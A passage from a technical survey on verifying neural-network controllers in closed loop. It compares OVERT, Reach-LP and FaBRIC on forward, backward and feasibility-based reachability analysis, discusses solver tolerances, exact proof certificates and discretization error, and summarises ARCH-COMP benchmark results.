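| 3, 6 and 8 | 3 steps | 2 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 2 steps | 1 |
| 8 only | 8 steps | 1 |

After every second step the true set is an upright square again, so a box fits it exactly. Waiting three steps before restarting makes the optimization problems larger and the result worse. Few real systems repeat this neatly, but it is still better to restart at a step where the set is close to a box.

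Sidrane and colleagues alternate the two arrangements. The user supplies a list of interval lengths, so [5, 10, 5] means restarting at steps 5, 15 and 20. For an interval of $n$ steps, OVERT does the following:

1. Build piecewise-linear bounds on the plant over the current box, store them, and compute the next box with one-step problems.
2. Repeat until the box for step $n-1$ is ready, then build the bounds for the last step over it.
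3. Join all $n$ stored sets of bounds and $n$ copies of the network into one problem that starts from the box at the beginning of the interval. Minimize and maximize each state variable at step $n$.
4. Restart from the resulting box.

The symbolic problem in step 3 depends on the intermediate boxes even though it does not restart from them. OVERT's bounds on the plant require a known range for each variable, and the boxes supply it. Larger boxes make these bounds looser, so some of the boxes' looseness carries into the symbolic problem. This is a reason to keep intervals short even when the solver could handle longer ones.

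Symbolic steps increased the running time on problem S2 in the paper, a pendulum whose controller has two layers of 50 neurons. With a new box after every step, the 25-step analysis took less than 4 minutes but could not prove that the angle stays within its safe limit. With symbolic intervals of 10, 10 and 5 steps, it proved this in just under 12 minutes. Both runs solve 100 MILPs, four for each of the 25 boxes. Only 12 of those in the second run span several steps, but they probably take most of its time, since the other 88 are one-step problems and the first run solved 100 of those in under 4 minutes. A ten-step problem contains 1,000 neurons, compared with 100 in a one-step problem.

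One-step boxes also failed on the pendulum's smaller controller, but symbolic steps improved the sets less on other plants. On TORA and the car, Sidrane and colleagues had to restart every five steps to keep the problems solvable. On cruise control, they used intervals of 20, 20 and 15 steps and saw a modest improvement, which they attribute to the closed loop itself. A sensible order is to try one-step boxes first and add symbolic steps if the proof fails. Reach-LP restarts at every step, and Everett and colleagues list computing several steps at once as future work.

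### Asking a yes-or-no question

A safety proof only has to show that no trajectory enters the unsafe set, so it does not require the reachable set. In its feasibility mode, OVERT adds the constraint that the state at step $t$ is unsafe, drops the objective, and searches for any solution. If there is none, step $t$ is safe. The tool repeats this for every step up to the horizon, always starting from the initial set.

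For TORA with three layers of 100 neurons, problem T3, this reduced the time from more than 18 hours to less than 9 minutes. Sidrane and colleagues note that computing a set with $n$ state variables means solving $2n$ optimization problems, while a feasibility query requires only finding one solution or showing that none exists. They also suspect that the wide layers make the optimization problems harder, but they did not test this.

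The set computation probably spent nearly all of its 18 hours on five-step MILPs. TORA has four state variables, so each box takes eight MILPs. With restarts at steps 5, 10 and 15, the set computation solves 96 one-step MILPs and 24 five-step ones. The feasibility mode also computes a one-step box after each query, because OVERT needs intervals for its bounds. It therefore solves about 120 one-step MILPs plus 15 queries, the longest of which spans 15 steps and 4,500 neurons. If the time reported for this mode covers all of this work, one-step MILPs are quick, which leaves about 45 minutes for each five-step MILP in the set computation.

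The slow problems were shorter than the longest feasibility query, and the margin probably explains why they were still slow. To find a maximum, the solver must rule out every higher value, even those only slightly higher, whereas a feasibility query only requires it to rule out values beyond the threshold. TORA's platform must stay between −2 and 2 and starts on an oscillation with an amplitude of about 1, so a loose relaxation may be enough to rule out a violation.

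Likewise, in the running example, the LP relaxation of the joint problem gives a largest next state of 0.75. If the limit is 0.8, the solver can rule out a violation without splitting any neurons. If the limit is 0.6, it needs one split, just as it does to find the exact maximum. A feasibility query should therefore save the most time when the system is safe by a wide margin.

The savings varied a lot between problems. Sidrane and colleagues write that feasibility queries were 10 to 100 times faster on all three TORA controllers, but their table shows a speedup of only three times for the smallest controller. On most other problems the two modes took similar amounts of time, with feasibility somewhat faster. They recommend feasibility queries whenever the set itself is not needed.

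Once computed, a reachable set can be used to check several properties, whereas a query-based analysis needs new queries for each one. In the car problem, the reachable sets never lay inside the goal, so the goal-reaching proof failed. They also never overlapped the goal, which proves the stronger result that the car cannot reach it within ten steps from any start in the initial set. The feasibility mode returned real counterexamples for the same problem, but a single counterexample does not show that every trajectory fails.

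The queries also grow with the horizon, because each one includes every step since the start. Sidrane and colleagues describe a variant that occasionally computes a symbolic box and restarts the queries from it. They did not need it for horizons of 15 to 55 steps, but they expect it would have made the shorter runs even faster.

### Splitting the initial set

Cutting the initial set into cells tightens the bounds on both the network and the plant. The union of the cells' reachable sets is sound because every starting state lies in some cell. The cells can be analyzed independently, so the work can be split across processors.

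In the running example, Reach-LP's affine bounds with their usual slope rule give these results for equal pieces of $[-1, 1]$:

| Pieces | Radius after one step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.667 |

Four pieces give the exact radius, because their edges fall on the network's kinks at −0.5 and 0.5. Six pieces give a worse result than four, because one of them runs from 1/3 to 2/3 and straddles the kink at 0.5. Using more pieces does not guarantee a tighter set unless they subdivide the old ones.

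Two pieces are enough if the tool also tunes its slopes. On $[0, 1]$ only the second neuron is unstable. A lower line of slope 0.5 gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the next state, which is exact. The slope rule picks 0 or 1, and both give a bound of −1. Tuning slopes and splitting can therefore partly replace each other, and tuning does not multiply the number of cells.

#### Two papers, two claims

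The two papers by Everett and colleagues report different results for splitting on the double integrator, with the same measure of error as before.

| Method | First paper: time (s) | First paper: error | Longer paper: time (s) | Longer paper: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 | 206 | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 347.14 | 19.35 | 670.26 | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 | 848 | 0.017 | 1,590 |
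| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 9.87 | 19.87 | 0.263 | 34 |

The abstract of the first paper by Everett and colleagues claims a tenfold reduction in looseness in half the computation time. The longer paper claims a fivefold reduction in 150 times less time. The tables support both claims: the ratios are 10.4 and 2.1 in the first, and 6.1 and 162 in the second. (A figure caption in the first paper gives the two factors the wrong way round.)

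Much of the speed difference comes from the longer paper's closed-form solution. With an LP solver, the same 16-cell run took 3.3 seconds, only 13 times faster than Reach-SDP. The baseline also took twice as long in the longer paper as in the first.

Both abstracts compare Reach-LP with splitting against Reach-SDP without it. When both methods use 16 cells, Reach-SDP is slightly tighter in the first paper and almost three times tighter in the longer one, but it takes far longer. Splitting made each method take 15 to 17 times as long. It reduced the error of Reach-LP, the looser method, by a factor of more than 40, and that of Reach-SDP by a factor of 11 to 17.

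#### Where to cut

Splitting the range of each state variable into four gives 16 cells for the double integrator and 4,096 for the quadrotor, which has six state variables. At 0.11 seconds per cell, analyzing the quadrotor would take only about seven and a half minutes. The space station model has 270 state variables, so halving each range would give about $10^{81}$ cells. Halving just ten of the ranges gives 1,024 cells, which would take about seven hours at 25 seconds each.

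An adaptive partitioner spends its cuts where the bounds are loosest. Everett and colleagues extend one they had built for networks in isolation:

1. Simulate random starting states and draw a box around the samples at each time step.
2. Analyze the whole initial set and put it on a list with its computed sets.
3. Take the cell whose computed sets extend furthest beyond the sampled boxes. If they lie inside the sampled boxes at every step, accept the cell.
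4. Otherwise, cut the cell in half, analyze both halves, and put them back on the list.
5. Stop when the list is empty or the budget runs out, and return the union of all computed sets.

The samples only decide where to cut, so poor sampling cannot make the result unsound, and the algorithm can stop at any time with a valid answer. In practice it needs a computational budget, because it can keep cutting a cell that it cannot improve. In the running example, the cell $[0.5, 1]$ has the exact next set $[-0.5, 0]$, but random samples almost never hit $-0.5$. The exact set therefore extends slightly beyond the sampled box, and the algorithm keeps cutting the cell.

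Splitting also reduces the wrapping effect, though less efficiently than symbolic steps do. For the 45° rotation with a safe limit of 3, cutting each side of the initial square into $k$ parts gives a half-width of $1 + 15/k$ at step 8, so proving safety requires $k = 8$, or 64 cells. Restarting every second step from a single box gives a half-width of 1 with problems only two steps long. With a neural network in the loop, the symbolic problem would contain two copies of the network, so the choice between splitting and symbolic steps depends on how many neurons are unstable. Sidrane and colleagues found in preliminary trials that splitting tightened OVERT's sets, but they left its effect on running time to future work.

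### Working backward from the target

Backward analysis starts from a target set and computes the states that lead into it. Everett and colleagues suggest choosing the direction of analysis according to which set is known in advance and which changes. If the goal is fixed and there are many possible starting points, one backward computation can cover them all, and an operator could check whether a robot's current state is in the resulting set before starting.

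Backward analysis can also give simple safety proofs. Suppose the example system must stay below 0.6 from the first step on. A state reaches 0.6 or more in one step only if it is at least 1.6, because the controller moves it down by 1. The threshold is 2.6 two steps back, 3.6 three steps back, and so on. All states at or above these thresholds lie outside the initial set $[-1, 1]$, and the same holds on the negative side by symmetry. This proves safety at every later step without fixing a horizon.

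Most cases are harder, because a network has no simple inverse. A ReLU that outputs 0 could have received any negative number, so tracing its output backward gives an unbounded set. The weight matrices may not be invertible either. Backward sets can also break into pieces. In the example, the states that reach the goal $[-0.25, 0.25]$ in one step are

$$[-1.25, -0.75]\ \cup\ [-0.25, 0.25]\ \cup\ [0.75, 1.25].$$

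The states in the two gaps overshoot the goal.

The direction of the approximation depends on the property. For an unsafe set, the analysis needs an outer set, which contains every state that might lead to it. For a goal, the analysis needs an inner set, which contains only states certain to reach it. A disturbance widens the gap between the outer and inner sets. If the example plant has process noise of up to 0.05, the middle interval becomes $[-0.3, 0.3]$ for states that may reach the goal and $[-0.2, 0.2]$ for states that are certain to reach it.

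#### Inner sets from linear programs

For linear plants, Everett and colleagues compute inner sets in three stages:

1. Ignore the network and find a box around all states from which some permitted control reaches the target. This takes two LPs per state variable.
2. Cut the box into cells and compute CROWN's affine bounds on the network over each cell.
3. In each cell, keep the states for which every control between the two bounds leads into the target. These states form a polytope.

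The network's real output lies between the bounds, so every state that survives stage 3 reaches the target. If the bounds are loose, few states survive. For the target $[-0.25, 0.25]$ and controls between −0.5 and 0.5, stage 1 gives the box $[-1.25, 1.25]$. Over this whole box, CROWN leaves the next state uncertain by 1.5, three times the width of the target, so no state survives. The states that reach the target form three intervals. Splitting the box into two equal cells recovers the outer two, and splitting it into four recovers all three exactly.

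The double integrator experiment shows a similar pattern. With the target $[2.5, 3] \times [-0.25, 0.25]$, coarse grids left clear gaps in the computed set, and finer grids of up to 16 by 16 cells left much smaller ones. The experiment covered only one backward step. For longer horizons, the algorithm uses each inner set as the next target, so any states missed in one step are also missing from the next target.

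The framework is less useful for targets to avoid than for targets to reach, though Everett and colleagues present it as useful for both. An inner set of an unsafe region contains only states that will certainly enter the region, but states outside the set may also enter it.

#### Outer sets and domain refinement

To compute an outer set, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reuses the forward encoding and changes the objective. The problem contains the current state $x$, the network, the enclosures of the plant and the next state $x'$, which must lie in the target. Minimizing and maximizing each component of $x$ gives a box that contains every state that could lead to the target.

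The encoding requires a region for $x$ before the solver can compute one. A forward step starts from a known box, but a backward step has only the operating domain, the whole region in which the system might run, and bounds over such a large region are loose. HyBreach-MILP, an earlier MILP tool, narrows the region using known limits on the controller's output, which helps only if those limits are tight.

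Domain refinement removes this requirement by solving the problem repeatedly, using each answer as the region for the next round. Everett and co-authors introduced this method for linear plants using CROWN bounds, and the FaBRIC paper extends it to nonlinear plants by rebuilding the plant's enclosures in each round.

The running example shows how refinement progresses when each round solves an LP with triangle relaxations. Let the operating domain be $[-3, 3]$ and the unsafe set be all states of 0.6 or more. The true one-step backward set in this domain is $[1.6, 3]$. The lower end of the computed interval moves as follows:

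| Round | Lower end |
|---|---|
| Start | −3 |
| 1 | −1.58 |
| 2 | −1.02 |
| 3 | −0.74 |
| 4 | −0.60 |
| 5 | −0.51 |
| 6 | −0.31 |
| 7 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 1.30 |
| 9 | 1.60 |

The interval overlaps the initial set $[-1, 1]$ until round 8. Progress slows in the middle rounds and then speeds up as the neurons become stable. In the FaBRIC paper, refinement stops when a round shrinks the region by less than about 1%, or after ten rounds. Those settings reach the exact answer in this example. With a threshold of 5%, refinement would stop after round 4 and prove nothing. FaBRIC encodes the network with binary variables, so it would solve this linear example in one round. On nonlinear plants, refinement still helps because the plant's enclosures get tighter as the region shrinks.

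As in the forward direction, an analysis several steps back can either use each outer box as the next target or keep several steps in one symbolic problem, which is tighter but larger. A hybrid version first computes the boxes one step at a time and then uses them as regions for the symbolic problem, much as OVERT does going forward.

#### Inner sets for nonlinear plants

FaBRIC finds inner sets by guessing a box inside the outer set and then certifying it with a forward analysis. The guess is valid if its forward set lies inside the target, no matter how the tool found it. The paper offers three ways to guess.

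SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate factor for each variable, and searches for the largest box that passes a forward analysis. It runs this analysis for every candidate box, which takes long if each run is slow. CRISP needs fewer forward analyses. It spreads sample points evenly over the outer box, keeps those that reach the target, and fits the largest box into their convex hull. CLEAN instead keeps the points that miss the target and finds the largest box that contains none of them. This requires solving a MILP in which the number of binary variables grows with the number of state variables and the number of points that miss the target.

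For the goal $[-0.25, 0.25]$, the backward set consists of three separate intervals inside the outer box $[-1.25, 1.25]$. SHARP shrinks the box to $[-0.25, 0.25]$, which is valid but leaves out the two outer intervals. CRISP finds successful points in all three intervals, but their hull also covers the gaps, so its guess is almost the whole outer box and fails certification. CLEAN can isolate one interval, but its box extends to the nearest failed samples, slightly past the true edge, so it may also fail. After a failure, the tool tries again with the rejected box as the new outer set, up to ten times in the experiments. The paper describes backward sets with holes as uncommon in practice and includes CLEAN for completeness.

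### Meeting in the middle

FaBRIC divides a horizon of $T$ steps into $F$ forward steps from the initial set and $B$ backward steps from the target. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the forward set at step $F$ must lie inside the inner backward set. To prove that it avoids a region, two conditions must hold:

- No forward set up to step $F$ meets the unsafe region.
- The forward set at step $F$ does not meet any of the outer backward sets for 0 to $B$ steps.

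The second condition needs all the backward sets because the system could enter the unsafe region at any of the remaining steps.

The paper keeps at least three quarters of the steps forward, because a backward step contains the forward problem and takes more computation. On TORA it uses 15 forward and 5 backward steps, and on the car 47 and 3. Error growth is probably another reason to keep the backward part short. If the closed loop multiplies distances between states by 0.8 at each step, an error shrinks to about a third after five forward steps but triples after five backward steps, which divide distances by 0.8. Forward analysis therefore controls errors better when the controller pulls states together, and backward analysis does when trajectories spread apart. This suggests choosing the division between forward and backward steps by how the trajectories behave, though the paper leaves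 optimizing the division to future work.

The experiments cover TORA, the car and the aircraft attitude model with six state variables, each with controllers of the competition's size, half that size and double that size. The paper reports that its method significantly improves on earlier tools for both outer and inner sets, and that combining forward and backward analysis performs better than forward analysis alone.

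The results call for caution for three reasons. The researchers had to reimplement BURNS, the only existing tool for inner sets of nonlinear systems, from its paper. On the attitude model, both earlier backward tools timed out unless they used coarser bounds on the plant, which explains part of their looseness there. The researchers also trained new controllers for all three systems. Retraining alone greatly changed OvertPoly's running time on TORA, so timings on the new controllers may not carry over to the competition's originals.

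## Checking that the computed bound is a proof

A computed reachable set proves safety only if the solver's output, the arithmetic behind it and the plant model are all sound. The solver's output is the quickest to check, so a reviewer can start there.

### Dual bounds and unfinished runs

While a MILP solver maximizes a coordinate of the next state, it tracks the primal value, which is the value of the best solution found so far, and the dual bound, which is the highest LP bound among the cases still open. The true maximum lies between them, and their difference is the optimality gap. Solvers usually stop at a small positive gap. For example, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) counts a nonlinear benchmark problem as solved once the relative gap reaches $10^{-4}$.

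The edge of a reachable box must come from the dual bound. Suppose a time limit stops the joint MILP of the running example right after its first LP relaxation, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. The best solution so far is $x = -0.25$, whose next state is 0.25, and the dual bound is 0.75. The minimum is symmetric. If the same limit applies at the second step, the results are as follows:

| | Primal value | Dual bound | Finished run |
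|---|---|---|---|
| Radius after step 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Radius after step 2 | 0.25 | 0.583 | 0.5 |
| Must $x$ stay within 0.4? | "Proved" (false) | Unknown | Violated from $x = -0.5$ |

Using the primal value as a bound makes the computed set too small, so the proof is false, and the error carries into the second step, which starts from that set. The dual bound keeps the proof valid but makes the interval looser. Sidrane and colleagues take both ends of every interval from the dual side and find that the gap between the primal and dual values adds little looseness in practice.

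After a time-out, a longer run could improve the bound by at most the gap, which is 0.5 here. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (2022) records this gap for every run that hits its time limit. A feasibility query has no objective, so a time-out leaves no bound. The status "no solution found in time" is easy to mistake for "infeasible", but only "infeasible" is a proof. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, because it resolves only some of its queries.

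### Rounding errors

The dual bound still holds if the solver stops early, but most solvers compute it in floating-point arithmetic. Because this arithmetic rounds results, they accept small constraint violations. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default allows constraint violations of up to $10^{-6}$ and accepts values within $10^{-5}$ of a whole number for integer variables.

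A large $M$ magnifies the second tolerance. The ReLU encoding contains the constraint $y \le Ma$, where $a = 0$ means that the neuron is off. With $M = 10^6$ and $a = 10^{-5}$, the solver treats $a$ as 0, but the neuron can still output 10. If the second neuron in the running example did this at $x = -0.5$, the next state would appear to be 20.5 instead of 0.5. With $M = 1.5$, the same tolerance gives 0.50003. This error causes false alarms, and it appears in the solution as a binary variable that is close to but not exactly 0 or 1.

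A false "infeasible" is worse than a false alarm, because it gives a false proof of safety. AIMMS's *GUROBI General Feasibility* warns that Gurobi may wrongly conclude that a problem is infeasible if the feasibility tolerance is too small. Tightening the tolerances to avoid false alarms can therefore cause false proofs.

Solvers can also give contradictory answers to problems near the edge of feasibility. Gurobi gives the example $x + 10^8 y = -1$ with $x, y \ge 0$, which has no exact solution. One algorithm may find $x = -1$ and report "infeasible", while another finds $y = -10^{-8}$ and accepts it. A reviewer can rerun a query with other tolerances and with presolving (the solver's initial simplification) switched off. If the answer changes, the result depends on rounding, but an unchanged answer is only some evidence that the result is right, not a proof. Gurobi states that it cannot provide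 a mathematical proof that a returned MILP solution is optimal.

#### Verified networks that failed

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, broke the robustness claims of MIPVerify, the MILP verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They attacked image classifiers in three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just certifies that no small change alters its label.
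2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the label.
3. Add random nudges of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel until the software that runs the network outputs a different label.

They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same network arithmetic and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. A fast GPU method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 successes, so a verified network can be safe on one machine but not on another.

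Looser methods had some accidental protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits but none of the darkened versions, because the slack in its bounds was larger than the remaining margin. Jia and Rinard still got a wrong result from CROWN by building a network for that purpose.

A tiny error changes a continuous controller's command only slightly, though it can flip a classifier's label. If rounding shifts the example controller's output by $10^{-6}$, the next state moves by $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which hardly matters when the set has radius 0.5 and the limit is 0.6. Rounding matters more for controllers that choose between discrete actions, because it can switch the action. Even a wide margin doesn't guarantee in general that the bound is correct, since the verifier's own error may be large. Jia and Rinard cite reports that MIPVerify returned "not a number" on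 pruned networks.

#### What OVERT's shift covers

In the pendulum example by Sidrane and colleagues, OVERT shifts its bounds on nonlinear functions by $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which is ten thousand times Gurobi's default feasibility tolerance. This shift widens the range of the next angular velocity by only 0.002 on each side.

The shift applies only where the plant has a nonlinear function. In TORA, three of the four update equations are linear, so they get no shift, and neither does the network. The shift therefore guards against errors in constructing and evaluating the plant's bounds, but not against errors in the solver.

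### Exact solvers and checkable proofs

A dual bound comes from multiplying constraints by nonnegative numbers and adding the results. In the running example, when the second neuron is off, the next state is $x' = 1 + x - 2y_1$. Adding $y_1 \ge 0$ and $y_1 \ge x + 0.5$ gives $2y_1 \ge x + 0.5$, so $x' \le 0.5$.

Suppose rounding turns the second multiplier from 1 into 1.01. The sum is then $2.01y_1 \ge 1.01x + 0.505$, and

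$$x' \le 0.495 - 0.01x + 0.01y_1.$$

A solver that ignores the leftover terms reports a bound of 0.495, which is unsound because the state can be 0.5. The leftover terms add at most 0.025, because $x \ge -1$ and $y_1 \le 1.5$, so 0.52 is a safe bound. Rounding every operation in the safe direction keeps the remaining arithmetic sound. Bounding the leftover terms requires a finite range for each variable in them, which the ReLU encoding already provides.

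SCIP 10.0, an open-source solver released in November 2025, includes such corrections in a new exact mode. This mode reads coefficients as exact fractions, uses no tolerances, and calls an exact LP solver when the faster corrections fail or extra precision is likely to help. In tests on general MILPs with a two-hour limit, Hojny and colleagues solved 161 instances in exact mode and 342 in the default mode. On the instances that at least one setting solved, exact mode took about 11 times as long as the default. These tests did not focus on networks, so the slowdown for closed loops may differ.

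SCIP can also write a certificate, a file that a separate program can check. For the claim that $x' \le 0.5$, the certificate would contain these steps:

- If the second neuron is off, the two constraints above give $x' \le 0.5$.
- If it is on, then $x' = 3x - 2y_1$. Twice the constraint $y_1 \ge x + 0.5$ gives $x' \le x - 1$, which is at most 0.
- The neuron is either off or on, so $x' \le 0.5$.

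Checking the certificate takes a few additions and comparisons and no search. SCIP's certificate format has a checker that has been formally proved correct. However, the certificate starts from the presolved problem, so certifying the original MILP in this format would require turning presolving off.

Developers of network verifiers have taken the same route because, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an extension of the verifier Marabou that produces proofs for several piecewise-linear activations. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that the proof for a safety query is a tree of cases, where each leaf holds multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. In the example, the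 query $x' \ge 0.6$ leads to $0.6 \le 0.5$ in one leaf and $0.6 \le 0$ in the other. The method in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) saves work by proving properties on a simplified network, and it usually attempts the proof only after a verifier has found no violation.

A certificate covers only the MILP that was solved. Jia and Rinard note that the MILP itself, including each neuron's bounds, must also be computed exactly or with safe rounding. The deployed network also makes rounding errors. One remedy is to bound its rounding error by some $e$ and add $\pm e$ to the control input as a disturbance, which widens the example's next set by $2e$ on each side. Jia and Rinard suggest another remedy, which is to quantize the network so that its outputs fall on a coarse grid and rounding restores the exact value.

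### The model and the machine

#### Discretization

Sidrane and colleagues warn that discrete-time and continuous-time problems are fundamentally different, even when one comes from discretizing the other, so they decline to compare OVERT with Sherlock. For example, the network issues a command every 0.1 time units in OVERT's version of TORA and once per time unit in Sherlock's, so the same 300-neuron controller forms two different closed-loop systems.

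A proof for a discretized plant can fail on the real one in two ways. The first is an error in the update rule. For example, if $\dot{x} = -x$ starts at 1, each Euler step of 0.1 multiplies the state by 0.9. This gives 0.349 after ten steps, but the true value is $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$. If the state must be below 0.36 at that time, the discrete model meets the requirement even though the real system violates it.

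By Taylor's theorem, each step omits a term equal to $0.005\,x(s)$ for some time $s$ within the step. The state only decreases, so $x(s)$ is at most the starting value, and the next state lies between $0.9x$ and $0.905x$. After ten steps the range is 0.349 to 0.369, which contains the true value. A discrete-time tool can include such a remainder as a disturbance if it has a bound on the state throughout the step.

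The second kind of failure happens between samples, even if the update rule is exact. The double integrator in the Reach-LP experiments matches a mass under constant acceleration for one time unit. If the mass starts at position 0 with velocity 0.5 and acceleration −1, it reaches 0.125 halfway through the step and returns to 0 at the end. A discrete-time proof that the position stays below 0.1 would not rule this out. If the acceleration stays within ±1, the position is always within 0.125 of the straight line between two samples, so proving a limit 0.125 tighter at the samples ensures that the original limit holds between them.

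Continuous-time tools such as Flow*, which Sherlock uses, enclose the true solution over each whole time interval, so their bounds account for discretization error and for states between time steps. Discretization errors may not show up in simulations of the discrete model, so a reviewer should simulate the differential equation with much smaller steps.

#### Disturbances, delay and wrong parameters

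Even a correct differential equation omits parts of the machine. In the running example, the state stays within 0.5, which satisfies a limit of 0.6. Each of the following changes breaks that limit:

- **Noise.** The sensor and process noise from the Reach-LP example raise the largest state to 0.65.
- **A stronger motor.** If the plant is $x' = x + 2.3u$, the state −0.5 moves to 0.65. The limit holds only for gains up to 2.2.
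- **Delay.** If each command arrives one step late and the first is zero, a state of 0.1 reaches 0.7 at the sixth step.

The analysis can cover such effects if the model includes them. For example, a gain between 1.9 and 2.1 is equivalent to a disturbance of at most 0.05, because $u$ never exceeds 0.5 in size. Reach-LP has noise terms, but OVERT's update rule does not. Modeling delay requires storing the previous command or measurement as an extra state variable. Dutta and colleagues assume that the network computes its command instantly, so their proofs do not cover delay.

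Fitting a plant model to data does not by itself give a guaranteed bound on the model's error. Sidrane and colleagues note that finding no counterexamples in a model without such a bound does not support a sound claim about the original dynamics. Measurements from the machine can reveal a mismatch with the model, but a finite set of them cannot rule one out.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

When the analysis computes sets, the outcome depends on how the set at a given step overlaps the region of interest.

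| Computed set at one step | Region to avoid | Goal region |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely outside the region | Safe at this step | No trajectory is in the goal at this step |
| Partly inside | Unknown | Unknown |
| Entirely inside | Every trajectory is unsafe | Every trajectory is in the goal |

Safety needs the first row at every step, while one step in the last row is enough to prove that the goal is reached.

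A solution to a feasibility query is an abstract counterexample, meaning a trajectory of the relaxed model that violates the requirement. The counterexample is spurious if the true system cannot follow that trajectory.

Suppose the next state of the plant $x' = x + 2u + 0.1x^2$ must stay below 0.58. With one secant above $x^2$, the solver can choose $x = -0.5$, $u = 0.5$ and the value 1 for $x^2$, which gives 0.6. But $x^2$ is actually 0.25, so the true update rule gives 0.525 from the same start and the counterexample is spurious. This does not prove safety, because another start might still violate the limit. With two secants, the largest computed state is 0.55, plus a small amount for OVERT's shift, and the proof succeeds.

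If the replay breaks the requirement, the property is false for the simulated system and no further proof is needed, so refutations are much easier to check than proofs. The replay should use the deployed network code and the most accurate plant model available, since a violation in an Euler model may not occur in continuous time. If the replay stays safe, the trajectory is still a good starting point for a local search.

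### Comparing the sets with simulations

A single simulated state clearly outside the computed set shows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the solver, the code or the simulation.

Sidrane and colleagues simulated one million trajectories and drew the convex hull around the states at each step. They describe this hull as an underapproximation of the true reachable set, but if the true set is not convex, the hull can contain states that no trajectory reaches. Checking that an enclosure contains the hull is still valid for boxes and other convex sets, because any convex set that contains all the samples also contains their hull. For a non-convex enclosure, one should test the samples themselves.

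On the pendulum, this check showed that NNV's sets at steps 21 to 25 missed true states near the origin. By step 24 the sets had shrunk to lines. A program that tests only whether the final set overlaps the unsafe region can accept such a misplaced line as a proof of safety. Even without simulations, a sudden collapse after steady growth is a warning sign, unless the controller really does pull all the states together that quickly.

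Random simulations easily reveal large errors in a bound but can miss small ones. In the running example, if the starts are uniform, half of all next states fall outside the false set $[-0.25, 0.25]$ from the primal value, so ten simulations have a 99.9% chance of exposing the error. If the computed radius were 0.4999 instead of 0.5, only about one simulation in 5,000 would land outside. With an error of $10^{-7}$, about one in five million would, so a million random runs would probably miss it. Choosing starts near the solver's worst case, here $x = -0.5$ and $x = 0.5$, finds such errors much faster.

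## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

Most of the timings so far come from papers whose authors tested their own method on problems they chose, often against rival tools they set up themselves. The main alternative is ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" at a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Since 2019 it has had a category for plants with neural network controllers, called AINNCS (artificial intelligence and neural network control systems).

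### How the competition works

The participating teams agree on the problems in an online forum. Each problem has a plant, a trained controller, an initial set and a requirement. The teams report whether their tool verified the requirement, falsified it or left it undecided, and how long the run took.

Each team tunes its own tool. In 2026, for instance, the developers of JuliaReach chose an error tolerance and the orders of the Taylor expansions separately for each problem, and often a way to split the initial set. The reported times exclude the work of finding these settings, so they show how a tool can perform when experts tune it. The organizers do not rank the tools, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) warn in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the agreed problems may suit some tools better than others.

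Almost all the plants are differential equations, with a controller that acts at fixed intervals. Discrete-time tools can use a forward Euler version instead. In 2019 the teams ran their tools on their own computers, but since 2023 all tools have run on one shared server.

### 2019: Sherlock, NNV and Verisig

Three tools entered the first edition, which had five problems. NNV computes reachable sets of the network layer by layer. Verisig turns a network with smooth activations into differential equations and passes them to Flow* together with the plant. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, give these results:

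| Problem | Sherlock | NNV | Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | under 4 s, part of the initial set | sets computed | part of the initial set |
| Plant with 3 states, 500 neurons | 41 s | out of memory | no result |
| TORA | 19 s | sets computed | no result |
| Unicycle car | 329 s | no result | no result |
| Cart-pole | no result | no result | first 0.5 s only |

Sherlock solved the most problems, but the three problems in the middle of the table came from its own developers' paper. Some of the other tools' failures had little to do with their methods. The NNV team skipped the car problem because the tool's implementation allowed only one control input. Verisig could not handle ReLUs, so its team retrained the controllers with tanh activations and analyzed different networks than the other two teams did.

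On the cruise control benchmark, Sherlock covered one twentieth of the initial set per run, so the whole set would take about 20 runs. Verisig covered a smaller piece per run and would need 640 runs.

The cart-pole controller always pushes with full force, either left or right. Whenever the computed set contains both states where it pushes left and states where it pushes right, the analysis has to follow two branches, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Verisig's team verified the requirement for half a second of the required 12. They split part of the initial set into 100 pieces, and each piece took 947 seconds on average, or about 26 hours in total.

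Sherlock's run times also depend heavily on settings. In a paper from the same year, Dutta and colleagues reported 37 seconds for TORA and 1,081 seconds for the car on a similar laptop, two to three times as long as in the competition. In the competition run on the car, Flow* took 97% of the time, and Sherlock's own part took about six seconds for all 50 control steps. On TORA, Sherlock's part took 88% of the time.

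### MILP-based tools after 2019

OVERT entered ARCH-COMP in 2020, alongside NNV, ReachNN\* and VenMAS, a tool from Imperial College London that also solves MILPs. VenMAS solved five of eight benchmarks, according to *Results of the ARCH-COMP20 are out!* (2020), a post by SAIL, the group that built it. The organizers counted seven problems that year, so SAIL may have counted a variant separately.

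No MILP-based tool has taken part since. This is probably in part because the plants run in continuous time, while OVERT needs a discrete-time update rule, and because many of the controllers use smooth activations, which OVERT's implementation does not support. The single pendulum, double pendulum and airplane problems in the 2026 set come from benchmarks that OVERT's developers proposed in 2020. Reach-LP has never entered, so the evidence on it still comes from its developers' own comparison with Reach-SDP.

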